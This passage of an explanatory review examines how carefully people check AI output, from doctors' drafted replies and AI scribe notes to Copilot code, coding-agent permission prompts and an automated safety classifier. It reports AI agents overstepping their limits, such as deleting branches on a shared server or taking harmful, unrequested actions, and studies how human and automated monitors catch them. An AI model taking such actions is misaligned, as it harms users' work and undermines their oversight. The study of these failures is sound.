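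Doctors can use few drafts and still miss errors, because they can reject a draft without checking its facts. Physicians in the studies that Hu and colleagues reviewed complained that drafts were too nice, were irrelevant or recommended appointments too readily. A doctor can see these faults at a glance, but may have to open the patient's record to find out that a draft gives the wrong advice about a medicine. Drafts can also be too much trouble to fix, since errors and unnecessary details add to the editing, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026).

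A low use rate doesn't show that clinicians checked the drafts they used. Suppose software writes 1,000 draft replies to patients, and 70 of them could cause serious harm. That is about the share Hu and colleagues report from a simulation with invented messages to cancer doctors. If clinicians reject 800 drafts for their tone and use the other 200, about 14 of those 200 will be dangerous. If they then miss two-thirds of the faults, as in the experiment by Biro and colleagues, about nine dangerous replies will reach patients. Hardly any would if clinicians had chosen the 200 by checking every draft against the patient's record, yet the use rate would still be 20%. Low use does protect patients, because about 47 dangerous replies would go out if clinicians used all 1,000 drafts and missed the same share of faults.

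Editing a draft is better evidence that somebody engaged with it. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* describes a near-universal need for clinicians in real-world pilots to edit drafts before sending them. But people can engage with a draft without correcting its errors, like the physicians who edited a faulty draft and left the fault in.

Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues also measured time. Clinicians who kept a good part of the draft took a median of 53 seconds to start their reply after opening the message, compared with 34 seconds for those who began from a blank box. The first group then spent less time writing, 74 seconds against 88, and the totals were about the same, at 153 and 157 seconds. Clinicians who kept the draft seem to have used the time they saved on writing to read.

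The extra 19 seconds is enough to read a typical draft once, but leaves almost no time to check it by, for example, looking up a test result. A typical draft that clinicians kept was 53 words long, which takes 11 to 18 seconds to read at the silent reading speeds of about 175 to 300 words a minute given in *From Tokens to Structure* (Su, Brasser and colleagues, 2026). Clinicians who discarded most of the draft had taken just as long to start, 54 seconds, so a longer pause doesn't indicate that a clinician was about to object. The comparison is also rough, because clinicians chose when to use the draft and may have started from blank when the question was simple.

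### What is missing from a clinical note

Doctors also use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the record of it. In a California trial described by Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of them for errors. Omissions were the most common problem, appearing in 18% of the assessed notes. The software had made something up in 11.5%, and in 9.3% it had misstated something from the conversation or attributed it to the wrong person. Errors that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected appeared in 5.3%.

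In one of those serious cases, the draft falsely stated that the patient had diabetes. In another, it left out the patient's account of weight loss and fatigue. A doctor can spot the first error by reading the note, but the second note may read perfectly well, and the doctor will notice the gap only by remembering the conversation. O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) reviewed 57 studies of such software in *For the record* and conclude that omissions may be particularly hard to spot for this reason. In terms of the cost-benefit rule, an omission makes a check slower and less likely to succeed.

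The 18% is probably too low, because the physicians assessed notes of their own consultations, typically about four hours later, and could not report an omission if they had also forgotten the missing detail.

Review can work very well when the errors are visible in the draft. O'Kane and colleagues cite a finding that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition is meant to transcribe everything said, so a reviewer mostly has to correct the text that is there. An AI scribe also leaves out some of what was said, and its users may catch omissions at a much lower rate.

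Doctors also leave things out of notes they write themselves. O'Kane and colleagues report that, in a direct comparison, AI left out less than clinicians did but added more irrelevant and invented material. So a doctor who accepts a draft with a gap may still end up with a fuller record than they would have written alone.

Editing records are weak evidence of how carefully physicians read these notes. Taylor and colleagues had editing data for 960 notes, and physicians left 14.9% of them unchanged. Leaving a note unchanged is not necessarily careless, since 68% of the notes that physicians assessed had no faults. In the median note, physicians changed 9% of the words, but the average for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. That range may reflect differences in style as much as in care.

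### Code that appears at the cursor

Programmers have had pre-filled drafts for longer than doctors. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, shows a suggestion in grey after the cursor while the programmer types, and one keystroke accepts it. For *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar and colleagues (2022) recorded 21 programmers working on short tasks with Copilot. Straight afterwards, each programmer watched the recording and labelled what they had been doing at each point.

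Participants using Copilot spent 22.4% of the session thinking about and verifying its suggestions, more than on any other activity, and 14% writing new code. An average session lasted 12.2 minutes and contained about 49 suggestions, which leaves a little over 3 seconds of checking per suggestion. Participants accepted about a third of the suggestions. Even if they had spent all the checking time on those, it would come to about 10 seconds each. Many suggestions were short, so a few seconds may often have been enough. The researchers planted no errors and had no group working without Copilot, so they could not tell how many errors participants missed or how much participants would have checked their own code.

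Some participants accepted a suggestion first and checked it later. Grey text is harder to read than code with normal colouring, and a suggestion may make sense only once the next few lines have appeared. When participants labelled a moment as putting off the thinking, their next action was to verify a suggestion 54% of the time. Acceptance is thus a poor measure of review for code in an editor, because the programmer can still read, run or delete the code and a colleague may review it later, whereas a doctor can't change a message after sending it.

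Eye-tracking measures reading more directly. *GazeCopilot* (2025), summarizing earlier eye-tracking work, describes programmers paying less attention to AI suggestions and delaying verification. One such experiment, *How Readable is Model-generated Code?* (2022), compared code from 21 participants working with Copilot against code from human pairs, in which one person types and the other watches. Paying less attention may do no harm if the suggestion is a routine line the programmer was about to type anyway.

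People who set out to check AI-written code look at it closely. Participants in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024) were asked to validate and fix such code, and they used much the same methods as for human code, such as stepping through a program while it ran. They also tended to look back and forth between the code and its comments, which explain in English what the code is for. This is a sensible way to understand a program, but it is a weak check if the model wrote both, because the comments can accurately describe code that does the wrong thing.

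### Do programmers spend the saved time on checking?

Newer tools write whole programs on request, so they save far more typing but leave far more code to read. In *How Do Developers Interact with AI?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 76 developers 25 minutes for a practical task in Python or Java, then had them label recordings of their own work. The share of activities labelled as reading and understanding was about 15 percentage points lower among the 62 who used AI than among the 14 who did not, and the share labelled as running the code was about 10 points higher. On the Python task, the AI users often pasted in the AI's code, ran it and moved on if it seemed to work.

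Running code is often a better check than reading it. It catches a program that crashes, but it can miss one that runs but gives wrong results. Of the 62 AI users, 32 finished every part of their task, but only 10 of those had every part right. The time limit probably explains some of this, and none of the developers without AI finished. Wu and colleagues put developers who rarely or never used AI into the group without it, so the gap in reading between the groups may partly reflect habits the developers already had.

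Saghi, Huang and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance*, avoided that problem by having the same 20 students program both with and without Copilot, in random order. With Copilot, the students had fewer but longer periods of verification, which here included debugging. The 16 students who had left the coding to the AI said they went through its work afterwards, 11 of them by hand. But the differences in verification were not statistically significant and could easily be due to chance, so the study only weakly supports the idea that people spend saved time on checking.

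The students used some of the saved time to finish sooner. They spent 703 minutes in total on the tasks without Copilot and 566 minutes with it, about a fifth less. They also spent less time coming up with ideas, a statistically significant difference, and one student said that with an AI at hand "I could just stop thinking at any moment". Spending less time on ideas could affect review, because someone who has worked out an approach can compare the AI's code with it, much as people in the experiment by Park and colleagues used a wait to form their own estimate.

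Raters still judged more of the students' solutions correct with Copilot (32 of 40) than without it (18 of 40). A student who thinks less and doesn't check more can still hand in better work if the tool is good enough, which is a reason to check less under the cost-benefit rule. But seven of the 40 assisted solutions were wrong, and a student who trusted the tool completely would have handed those in too.

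Programmers differ widely in how much they say they check AI-generated code. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) cites a study in which 75% of participants said they read every line. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) looked at blog posts and similar sources about vibe coding, where people describe what they want and largely ignore the code. The most common approach to quality in those accounts was to skip checking (36%). In another 18%, people believed the code worked without looking at it. People who write about vibe coding are not typical programmers, and professionals have good reason to say they read everything, so most users probably check more than the vibe coders do and less than the professionals claim.

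### How much is due to the draft being filled in?

Most of this research only observed people using a drafting tool. Biro and colleagues gave every physician drafts, the Dutch clinicians chose when to use one, and the programmers in the study by Mozannar and colleagues all had Copilot. People in these studies may have let errors through because the draft was already in place, because they trusted it, or because the errors were hard to find. They might have missed the same errors in a draft they had to copy into the box themselves.

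Saghi and colleagues varied whether students had AI help, but they had turned off the feature that fills in code at the cursor. In early trials, it had often supplied a complete or nearly complete solution before students had begun to think, which frustrated them. In the main experiment, students had to ask for code in a chat window, so the results apply only to having an AI to ask. The early trials are only a hint that a pre-filled answer may keep people from thinking a problem through, even when they would have liked to.

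In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 25 physicians to get AI drafts immediately and 27 to get them later, and compared both groups with 70 who had none. According to Hu and colleagues' summary of the results, physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading, took no less time to reply and sent longer replies. Some kept the draft's pleasantries and rewrote the substance. This is the best evidence that having a draft does not simply stop doctors reading. But a draft gives doctors more to read, so longer reading times don't necessarily mean closer inspection, and the study did not measure how many errors the doctors caught.

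How a draft appears can also change how people look at it. Su and colleagues had 53 people read three short programs while a camera tracked their eyes. One program was on screen from the start, one appeared character by character, and one appeared in meaningful chunks, with the outline first. When the code appeared gradually, people's eyes stopped less often but for longer. The researchers had to slow the display to reading speed, because a current model can write code at least 20 times faster than a person reads. Participants also knew they would be asked questions afterward, so they had a reason to read every program, and they didn't have to decide whether to accept the code.

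A direct test would give two groups of doctors the same drafts with planted errors. One group would find each draft in the reply box, ready to send, and the other would see it beside an empty box and have to copy it across. Any difference in the share of errors caught would then come only from the effort needed to accept a draft. None of these studies made that comparison, so they don't show that the filled-in box caused physicians to miss two-thirds of the faulty drafts in the simulation.

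## Do people read the permission prompts that agents show them?

A permission prompt stops a coding agent mid-job until the user answers, so any time the user spends reading it delays the work. A doctor, by contrast, can leave a drafted reply for as long as they like.

### What a prompt looks like

Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, shows a typical permission prompt in its documentation. Under the heading "Bash command" (Bash is a program that runs typed commands) are the description "Run the test suite", the command "npm test" and a question asking whether to proceed. The user can choose yes, yes without being asked again about commands that begin this way, yes with a switch to auto mode, or no. In auto mode, a separate AI model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, reviews the agent's actions in place of the user and blocks those it classifies as risky.

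In manual mode, Claude Code lists folders and searches files without a permission prompt, because those commands only read data. It shows a prompt before editing a file or running most other commands.

Users can read a prompt in full and still not know what they are approving. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 reports of agents damaging users' files, and in 31 of them part of the problem was a prompt that showed a command but not its effect on the files.

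How often prompts appear depends on the agent and its settings. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI, its maker. In manual mode, 720 of them, or about one in 14, would have interrupted the user. An agent can take many actions in a minute, and one developer whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the number of security decisions at dozens or hundreds a day. Many users no longer face so many, because new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode since August 2026.

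### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. The August 2026 announcement later put the rate at 97%, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many users click through by reflex.

But a careful reviewer can also have an approval rate that high. OpenAI's automatic reviewer for Codex approved 713 of the 720 requests in the sample, or 99%, yet it refused about 90% of the overreaching actions in a test set that OpenAI built. The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret, because the agent may have improved and its users may have changed.

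Salerno and colleagues surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved them by default, with some picking more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

Under the cost-benefit rule, it makes sense for users to reserve their attention for risky requests. But to do that, they have to look at each prompt long enough to notice whether it is routine.

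### One dangerous command among the routine ones

To test whether people notice a dangerous permission prompt, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no damage.

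The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers stopped only 6 that the classifier allowed. The other figures in this table come from subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
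| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers and the classifier had both checked every command, they would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers were also less likely to refuse the commands that the classifier missed (5%) than the ones it blocked (15%).

The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts, while the classifier's catch rate stayed flat. Habituation would produce this decline, but so would boredom or a growing belief that the prompts were harmless. Anthropic does not report whether the vendor timed the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, the people who had already answered 50 prompts may simply have been the ones who clicked fastest.

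The 5% is barely above the 3% of harmful prompts that someone would catch by refusing prompts at random at the same rate as Claude Code's users. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless prompts, so it is unclear how much even their few refusals late in a session were based on judgement.

Repetition can't be the main reason for the low catch rate, because Anthropic's testers missed five out of six dangerous commands even early on. Participants in the app-store experiment by Vance and colleagues at first rejected 87% of the risky apps, but they knew which permissions to look for, whereas Anthropic's testers had to recognise a dangerous command unaided. The two experiments differ in many other ways, but the size of the gap suggests that people do much better when they know what to look for.

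### Would people be more careful with their own files?

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a deleted folder wouldn't have hurt them. Under the cost-benefit rule, even a two-second check isn't worthwhile when there is no loss to prevent. A developer with a week of unsaved work has a much better reason to read the prompts.

Other features of the experiment may have made the testers' catch rate too high. People tend to take more care when they know someone is evaluating them. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, while an agent's real mistakes often look like part of the task. In one incident Anthropic describes, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (unused parallel versions of the code), and the agent set about deleting branches on a shared server. A developer who had just asked for a clean-up could easily approve the deletions.

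Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It had built the classifier, and it published the experiment in the same announcement that made auto mode the default. The announcement also promotes auto mode as a way to get more done, citing about 25% more pull requests from users on business plans. Small choices in the experiment's design can't explain the gap between 13.6% and 89%, but subtler commands could have produced quite different rates for both people and the classifier.

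Anthropic's data from real work support the same conclusion, but less strongly. They come from sessions in May and June 2026 that the company's safety system had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and an AI model graded the harm. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety system flags. If it flags more harmless sessions in auto mode, the harmful share there will be lower even if auto mode prevents no harm.

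### Do people read more carefully when there are fewer prompts?

Anthropic's experiment had no group that saw fewer prompts, so it can't show whether prompting people less often would make them more attentive. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) offers a rough test. In it, 113 people without a software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were part of the assigned tasks, such as booking an airport ride, and seven went beyond them, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass.

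One group had to approve all 18 actions. For a second group, an AI reviewer approved eight of the necessary actions and asked people about the other ten, which included all seven that overstepped. The first group blocked 59.6% of the overstepping actions and the second blocked 53.9%, so removing almost half of the prompts did not visibly improve protection. The second group spent longer on each prompt, about 12 seconds compared with 8, but perhaps only because the AI reviewer had already handled the easy ones.

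Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire people, so the result may not hold for a programmer on the hundredth prompt of the day. It is still evidence against the idea that people will automatically read more closely when an agent shows fewer prompts.

Both groups did far better than Anthropic's testers, possibly because the prompts described each action in plain language, including the money, data or recipient involved. But an approval in Yan's experiment wasn't always an oversight. Of the 34 people who saw every prompt, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do, but only 7 let it post publicly that they were travelling. Many of the 30 probably read the request to phone the airport and liked the idea.

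A third group decided beforehand whether to always allow each kind of action, never allow it or have the assistant ask. They mostly chose to be asked, saw about 11 prompts each and blocked only about 40% of the overstepping actions. They still rated their control about as highly as everyone else did, which is another reason not to rely on people's own accounts of how well they supervise.

### Why do users reject so many more plans?

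Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of single actions, which Anthropic suggests is a sign that users scrutinise plans more.

Users may well read plans more carefully than commands, but users who read both with equal care would also reject 39% of plans and 3% of commands if those were the shares they disliked. A safe plan may still not be what the user wanted, perhaps because it uses the wrong tool or does too much at once. A command to run the tests rarely raises such objections.

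Sending back a plan is also a normal way to continue the discussion, whereas rejecting a single command without adding a comment makes Claude Code stop altogether. A user with a mild doubt about a command may therefore let it run and look at the result.

If users do read plans more closely than other prompts, that may be a sensible choice rather than a sign that they have stopped noticing the others. A plan is in ordinary language, so it is easier to check than a command, and a fault in it could waste the next hour's work. Anthropic has not reported testing users with deliberately faulty plans, so nobody knows what share of faulty plans users catch. The 39% does rule out that users approve everything an agent shows them.

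### From approving to interrupting

Some users stop answering prompts but still step in when they see something wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people's use of Claude Code changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval for the agent's actions in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions.

More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds. Anthropic's researchers conclude that experienced users are moving from approving each step to watching and intervening, and are not necessarily giving up oversight.

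Part of the increase in interruptions may come from turning prompts off. Users who do this can no longer redirect the agent by refusing a prompt, so they have to interrupt it instead. Interruptions could therefore go up even if people objected to the agent's work less often. Anthropic's researchers add that experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more human input. The sample covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by publication in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have worked differently from the start.

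The increase is also modest. About 91% of experienced users' turns run without interruption, and The Decoder, a news site, reported the increase under a heading saying that these users "don't intervene much more often".

Not every interruption is a review, either. Anthropic's researchers had an AI model sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the largest share, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. Preventing a dangerous action was not among the common reasons listed.

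Watching an agent works best when its mistakes are visible. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong in ways that didn't show. Participants who missed the hidden defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it. A user who waits for something to look wrong will let such defects through, and may also be too late to stop a harmful command, which can finish in less than a second.

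### What browser warnings show

Web browsers asked people to make security decisions long before AI agents did. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) challenged the common belief that people ignore browser security warnings, using data on more than 25 million warnings that Firefox and Chrome showed during ordinary browsing. Users clicked past a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malware and phishing (fake sites that steal passwords), and a quarter of Chrome's.

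The browsers differed more on certificate warnings, which appear when a browser can't confirm that its connection to a site is secure. Users clicked past 33% of these in Firefox and 70% in Chrome. TechCentral.ie's *Study finds Internet users actually heed browser warnings* points to several design differences. Chrome's warning took one click to dismiss and Firefox's took three. Firefox also showed a picture of a policeman and called the site "untrusted". The browsers may also have attracted different kinds of users, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one feature.

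Google later tested the effect of design in a field experiment on Chrome's certificate warning. A version whose appearance steered people towards the safe choice raised the share who heeded the warning by nearly 30 percentage points. This is good evidence that design changes what people do, but people may press the most prominent button without understanding the danger.

Permission prompts can't easily copy this approach. A browser shows a warning when it has detected a problem, so it can recommend turning back. A coding agent shows a prompt because an action belongs to a type that might be dangerous, and most such actions are fine. In OpenAI's sample, the automatic reviewer refused 7 of 720 requests. If the reviewer was right, a prompt that steered users towards "no" would have been wrong about 99% of the time, and users would soon learn to ignore it.

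The browser research therefore suggests that people can respond well to prompts that are fairly rare, explain the danger and are usually right. Akhawe and Felt recommended showing users fewer alerts, according to CRN's *Google Chrome Users May Suffer From Attack Warning Fatigue*. Judging by Yan's results, that may not be enough by itself.

### Does removing the prompts remove oversight?

A permission prompt is often a person's last chance to stop an action, and people do sometimes use it. Anthropic accepts that for someone who approves every action carefully, auto mode is "arguably a regression". The developer Willison, who thinks auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, points out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. Prompts may also help users follow what an agent is doing. Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners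 build their understanding of an agent mainly from what they can see of its work, and several felt unsure what happened out of sight.

The opposing view is that the prompts had already stopped providing oversight. People who approve 86% of clearly dangerous commands are not usefully supervising the agent, but their recorded approvals suggest that they are. Many answers may also be too predictable to add much information. Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which personal data an assistant could share in various situations, and software could predict their decisions with 85% accuracy. However, these decisions weren't always good ones, since participants often allowed more or less sharing than the task needed.

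Which view is right depends partly on whether some users are consistently more careful than others. Anthropic's experiment can't show this because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Every tester may have had about a one-in-seven chance of noticing it, or one tester in seven may read every prompt while the rest read none. In the second case, the careful minority would lose some protection under auto mode, but not much on commands like these, since the classifier also blocked 137 of the 143 that testers stopped.

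The evidence suggests that the prompts did little to help typical users catch clearly dangerous commands. This supports replacing the prompts with a better check rather than just switching them off, which would have cut the testers' catch rate from 13.6% to zero.

There is more reason to keep a person involved when the danger depends on something only the user knows, such as whether anyone still needs a folder. Anthropic found that when its classifier let a harmful action through, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. The user is the best judge of what they agreed to, provided they read the prompt.

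In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps on the same three plans, although its published data covered only Claude Code. Programmers can usually test an agent's work and restore an earlier version of a file. People who use an agent to send email or make payments often can't undo its mistakes, so a wrong approval by a person or a classifier may do more harm.

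## Does faster code review mean less thorough code review?

Most research on code review dates from before AI agents wrote much code, when the author of a change was a colleague who could explain it. Researchers have retested only some of the findings since then.

Finding defects is one purpose of code review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) also lists sharing knowledge, training newcomers, keeping the team aware of changes, and governance, which includes making someone besides the author accountable for a change. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that 77% of the problems reviewers found, such as misleading documentation, concerned how easy the code would be to maintain, and 23% concerned what it did. So even when a change has no bugs, a colleague who approves it without reading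 it may leave the author as the only person who understands the code.

Formal inspection, a code review method from the 1970s, required developers to study the code in advance and then meet to discuss it. Rigby, German and colleagues (2014), in *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects*, note that few companies adopted inspections because they took so much time. Most teams now review online, where each person reads a change when it suits them and approves it with a click. This saves everyone a meeting, but it also makes it easier to approve code without reading it.

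### Queue time and reading time

"Review time" can mean the time a change waits for a reviewer or the time the reviewer spends reading it. Suppose a programmer submits a change at 10:00, and a colleague opens it at 15:00, reads it for 20 minutes and approves it. The review takes 5 hours and 20 minutes in total. If the colleague opened it at 11:00 and read it just as carefully, the total would be 75% shorter. If they opened it at 15:00 and approved it without reading it, the total would be only 6% shorter.

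A team therefore can't tell from its turnaround time how thorough its reviews are. Under the cost-benefit rule, a shorter queue shouldn't affect thoroughness. But a long queue can make reviewers hurry, since every minute spent on one change delays the others.

### How fast can people review code?

In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, by developers who followed the Personal Software Process and reviewed their own work. Review pace significantly affected the share of defects that reviews removed, even after the researchers accounted for the developers' ability. At the recommended pace of 200 lines an hour or slower, code reviews found more than half of the defects. A 400-line change takes at least two hours to review at that pace.

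The best-known figures on reviewing other people's code come from Cisco, where 50 developers did 2,500 reviews in the ten months to May 2006. SmartBear, which made the review software they used, analysed the data. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* reports that reviewers found far fewer defects per 1,000 lines when a change was longer than 200 lines. The article recommends reviewing at most 400 lines at once, at no more than 400 to 500 lines an hour. It suggests that a reviewer going faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all.

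These limits look more exact than the data allow. In *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, the software developer Conley explains that the defect counts come from a sample of 300 reviews, because the records in SmartBear's software weren't reliable enough. Reviewers found no defects in 61% of the sampled reviews. The study also counted any code change that wouldn't have happened without the review as a defect, so a clearer variable name would count.

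The finding about size is partly arithmetic. Three defects found in a 100-line change amount to 30 per 1,000 lines, while three found in a 1,000-line change amount to 3 per 1,000. The density would therefore fall as changes got longer even if reviewers found the same number of defects in each one. In that case, reviewers would be missing more defects in long changes only if those changes contained more, and nobody knows how many defects these changes contained.

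When reviewers went faster than 450 lines an hour, they found a below-average density of defects in 87% of cases. They may have missed defects because they hurried, or they may have gone quickly because the code was simple and had few defects. The second possibility is less likely to explain Kemerer and Paulk's result, because they measured the share of defects that a review removed, and that share doesn't fall just because a program has few defects.

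Researchers didn't set the review pace in either study, so conscientious work in general could explain part of both results. Rastogi and colleagues controlled the pace in their experiment on AI predictions, and people caught more errors with 25 seconds than with 10. Together, these studies make it likely that people miss more when they rush. They don't establish that 400 lines an hour is safe and 600 is not, and there seems to be no large retest of these limits on recent code.

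### Are reviewed changes less likely to cause bugs?

A team can approve every change while reviewing very few of them. In *The impact of code review coverage and code review participation*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues distinguished coverage, the proportion of changes that went through review, from participation, how involved the reviewers were. They compared both with the number of defects found after release in three open-source projects: Qt, which programmers use to build apps, and VTK and ITK, which process images.

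They estimated that a component (a part of the program) could have up to two extra defects because of low coverage and up to five because of low participation. The larger estimate for participation suggests that review does little good if reviewers barely engage with the change.

The analysis accounted for other likely causes of bugs, such as a component's size and complexity, according to Chuniversiteit's summary. But it couldn't rule out all of them. A rushed team may skimp on testing as well as review, and a component that few people understand may have both more bugs and less discussion.

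*Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) studied bugs that got past reviewers in a much larger dataset of 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects. It counted a file as having had such a bug if the next pull request to change that file fixed a bug in it. The share of files with these bugs was above 60% in pull requests that changed two or three files, over 59% in those that changed 20 or more, and lowest, at 35.1%, in those that changed ten.

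This complicates the advice to keep changes small. Rahman and colleagues suggest that a reviewer may not see enough of the surrounding code to judge a very small change. Another possible reason is that small changes often repair troublesome code, which soon needs another repair. The measure is also crude, because the next pull request may fix a bug that was there long before. By this measure, reviewers missed a bug in 57% of the files in the study. Rahman and colleagues warn against treating ten files as an ideal size.

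The results on comments are easier to interpret. Each additional file in a pull request lowered the odds that a given file received a comment by about 8.7%, so ten more files would lower them by about 60%, as one would expect if reviewers have limited attention to divide among files. Files that later needed a bug fix had 17% higher odds of having received a comment, probably because reviewers comment more on difficult code. A comment shows that someone looked at a file, but it is poor evidence that they found what was wrong with it.

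### Does the order of the files matter?

GitHub and most other review tools list changed files alphabetically. Reviewers therefore don't have to decide where to start, but a file's name affects how much attention it gets.

*First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people miss more bugs in files that appear later in a code review. The researchers asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a change to five short files. The first and last files each contained a bug, and the researchers swapped the two files for about half of the participants.

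One bug denied a discount to some customers who were entitled to it. When its file came first, 34 of 56 people found the bug (61%), compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when it came last. The other bug added an extra charge to orders from the UK. It was found by 26 of 50 people (52%) when its file came first and 24 of 56 (43%) when it came last, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. About three-quarters of them said that the files' position had not affected whether they found the bugs.

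Careless reviewers are probably under-represented in these results. Of the 372 people who opened the experiment, the researchers kept only those who finished it, and removed anyone who spent less than ten minutes and left no remarks.

Comments in real reviews show a similar pattern. Fregnan and colleagues examined 219,476 pull requests and found that files listed later received fewer comments, even after allowing for the number of added lines and whether the file was a test. Shape of Code's *Impact of number of files on number of review comments* (2022) reanalysed the data and put the drop at around 16% per file. *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process* (2023) repeated the comparison on the code of IntelliJ IDEA, a program for writing software, and tested alphabetical order against random order.

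The effect on bugs looks much smaller in practice than in the experiment. In Rahman and colleagues' data, the bug rate was 56.7% for files at the top of the list and 61.5% for files in 30th place. The correlation between position and bugs was only about 0.02, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Their crude measure of bugs may hide part of the effect. Reviewers also don't always follow the list. In a study that Rahman and colleagues cite, 44.6% departed from alphabetical order, often to start with the largest changes.

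### Does an AI-written review narrow what people look at?

Notes that point to particular lines can also direct a reviewer's attention. In about 15% of the Cisco reviews, the code's author had added explanatory notes, and reviewers found hardly any defects in those changes. Authors may have fixed their own mistakes while writing the notes, or reviewers may have checked only what the notes described. SmartBear read 300 of these reviews and chose the first explanation, because reviewers often disputed the notes or discussed other lines. Conley finds the second more believable, and points out that SmartBear published no figures on how often reviewers found defects in annotated lines.

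AI tools can now supply such notes for any change. Tufano and colleagues tested what happens when a reviewer starts from an AI-written review. They put 48 faults into 12 small programs and analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers. In a third of the reviews, the developer worked alone. In another third, the developer started from a review by ChatGPT, using GPT-4. In the rest, the developer started from a review that the researchers had written to list every planted fault but presented as AI-generated.

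| Starting point | Planted faults reported (median) | Distinct lines commented on | Total time (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI review | 50% | 484 | 37 minutes |
| ChatGPT's review | 50% | 371 | 42 minutes |
| Complete list of planted faults | 100% | 407 | 50 minutes |

Developers kept an average of 89% of the issues ChatGPT raised, and mostly commented on the lines it pointed to. ChatGPT's reviews already contained 42% of the planted faults on average, so the developers added few of their own. If they had searched as well as the people working alone, and if the faults they found had been independent of those ChatGPT found, the two together would have found about 71%. That figure would probably be lower in practice, since people and AI tend to notice some of the same faults, but it should still be well above 50%.

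ChatGPT's help seems to have replaced some of the developers' own searching. It didn't save them time, because they had to read each comment and check it against the code. The differences in time were not statistically significant, and developers were about equally confident in all three conditions. A review by a current model would probably contain more of the faults, which would improve the result even if people found no others themselves. The group given the complete list is the extreme case, although its results can't show whether people would have noticed a fault missing from the list.

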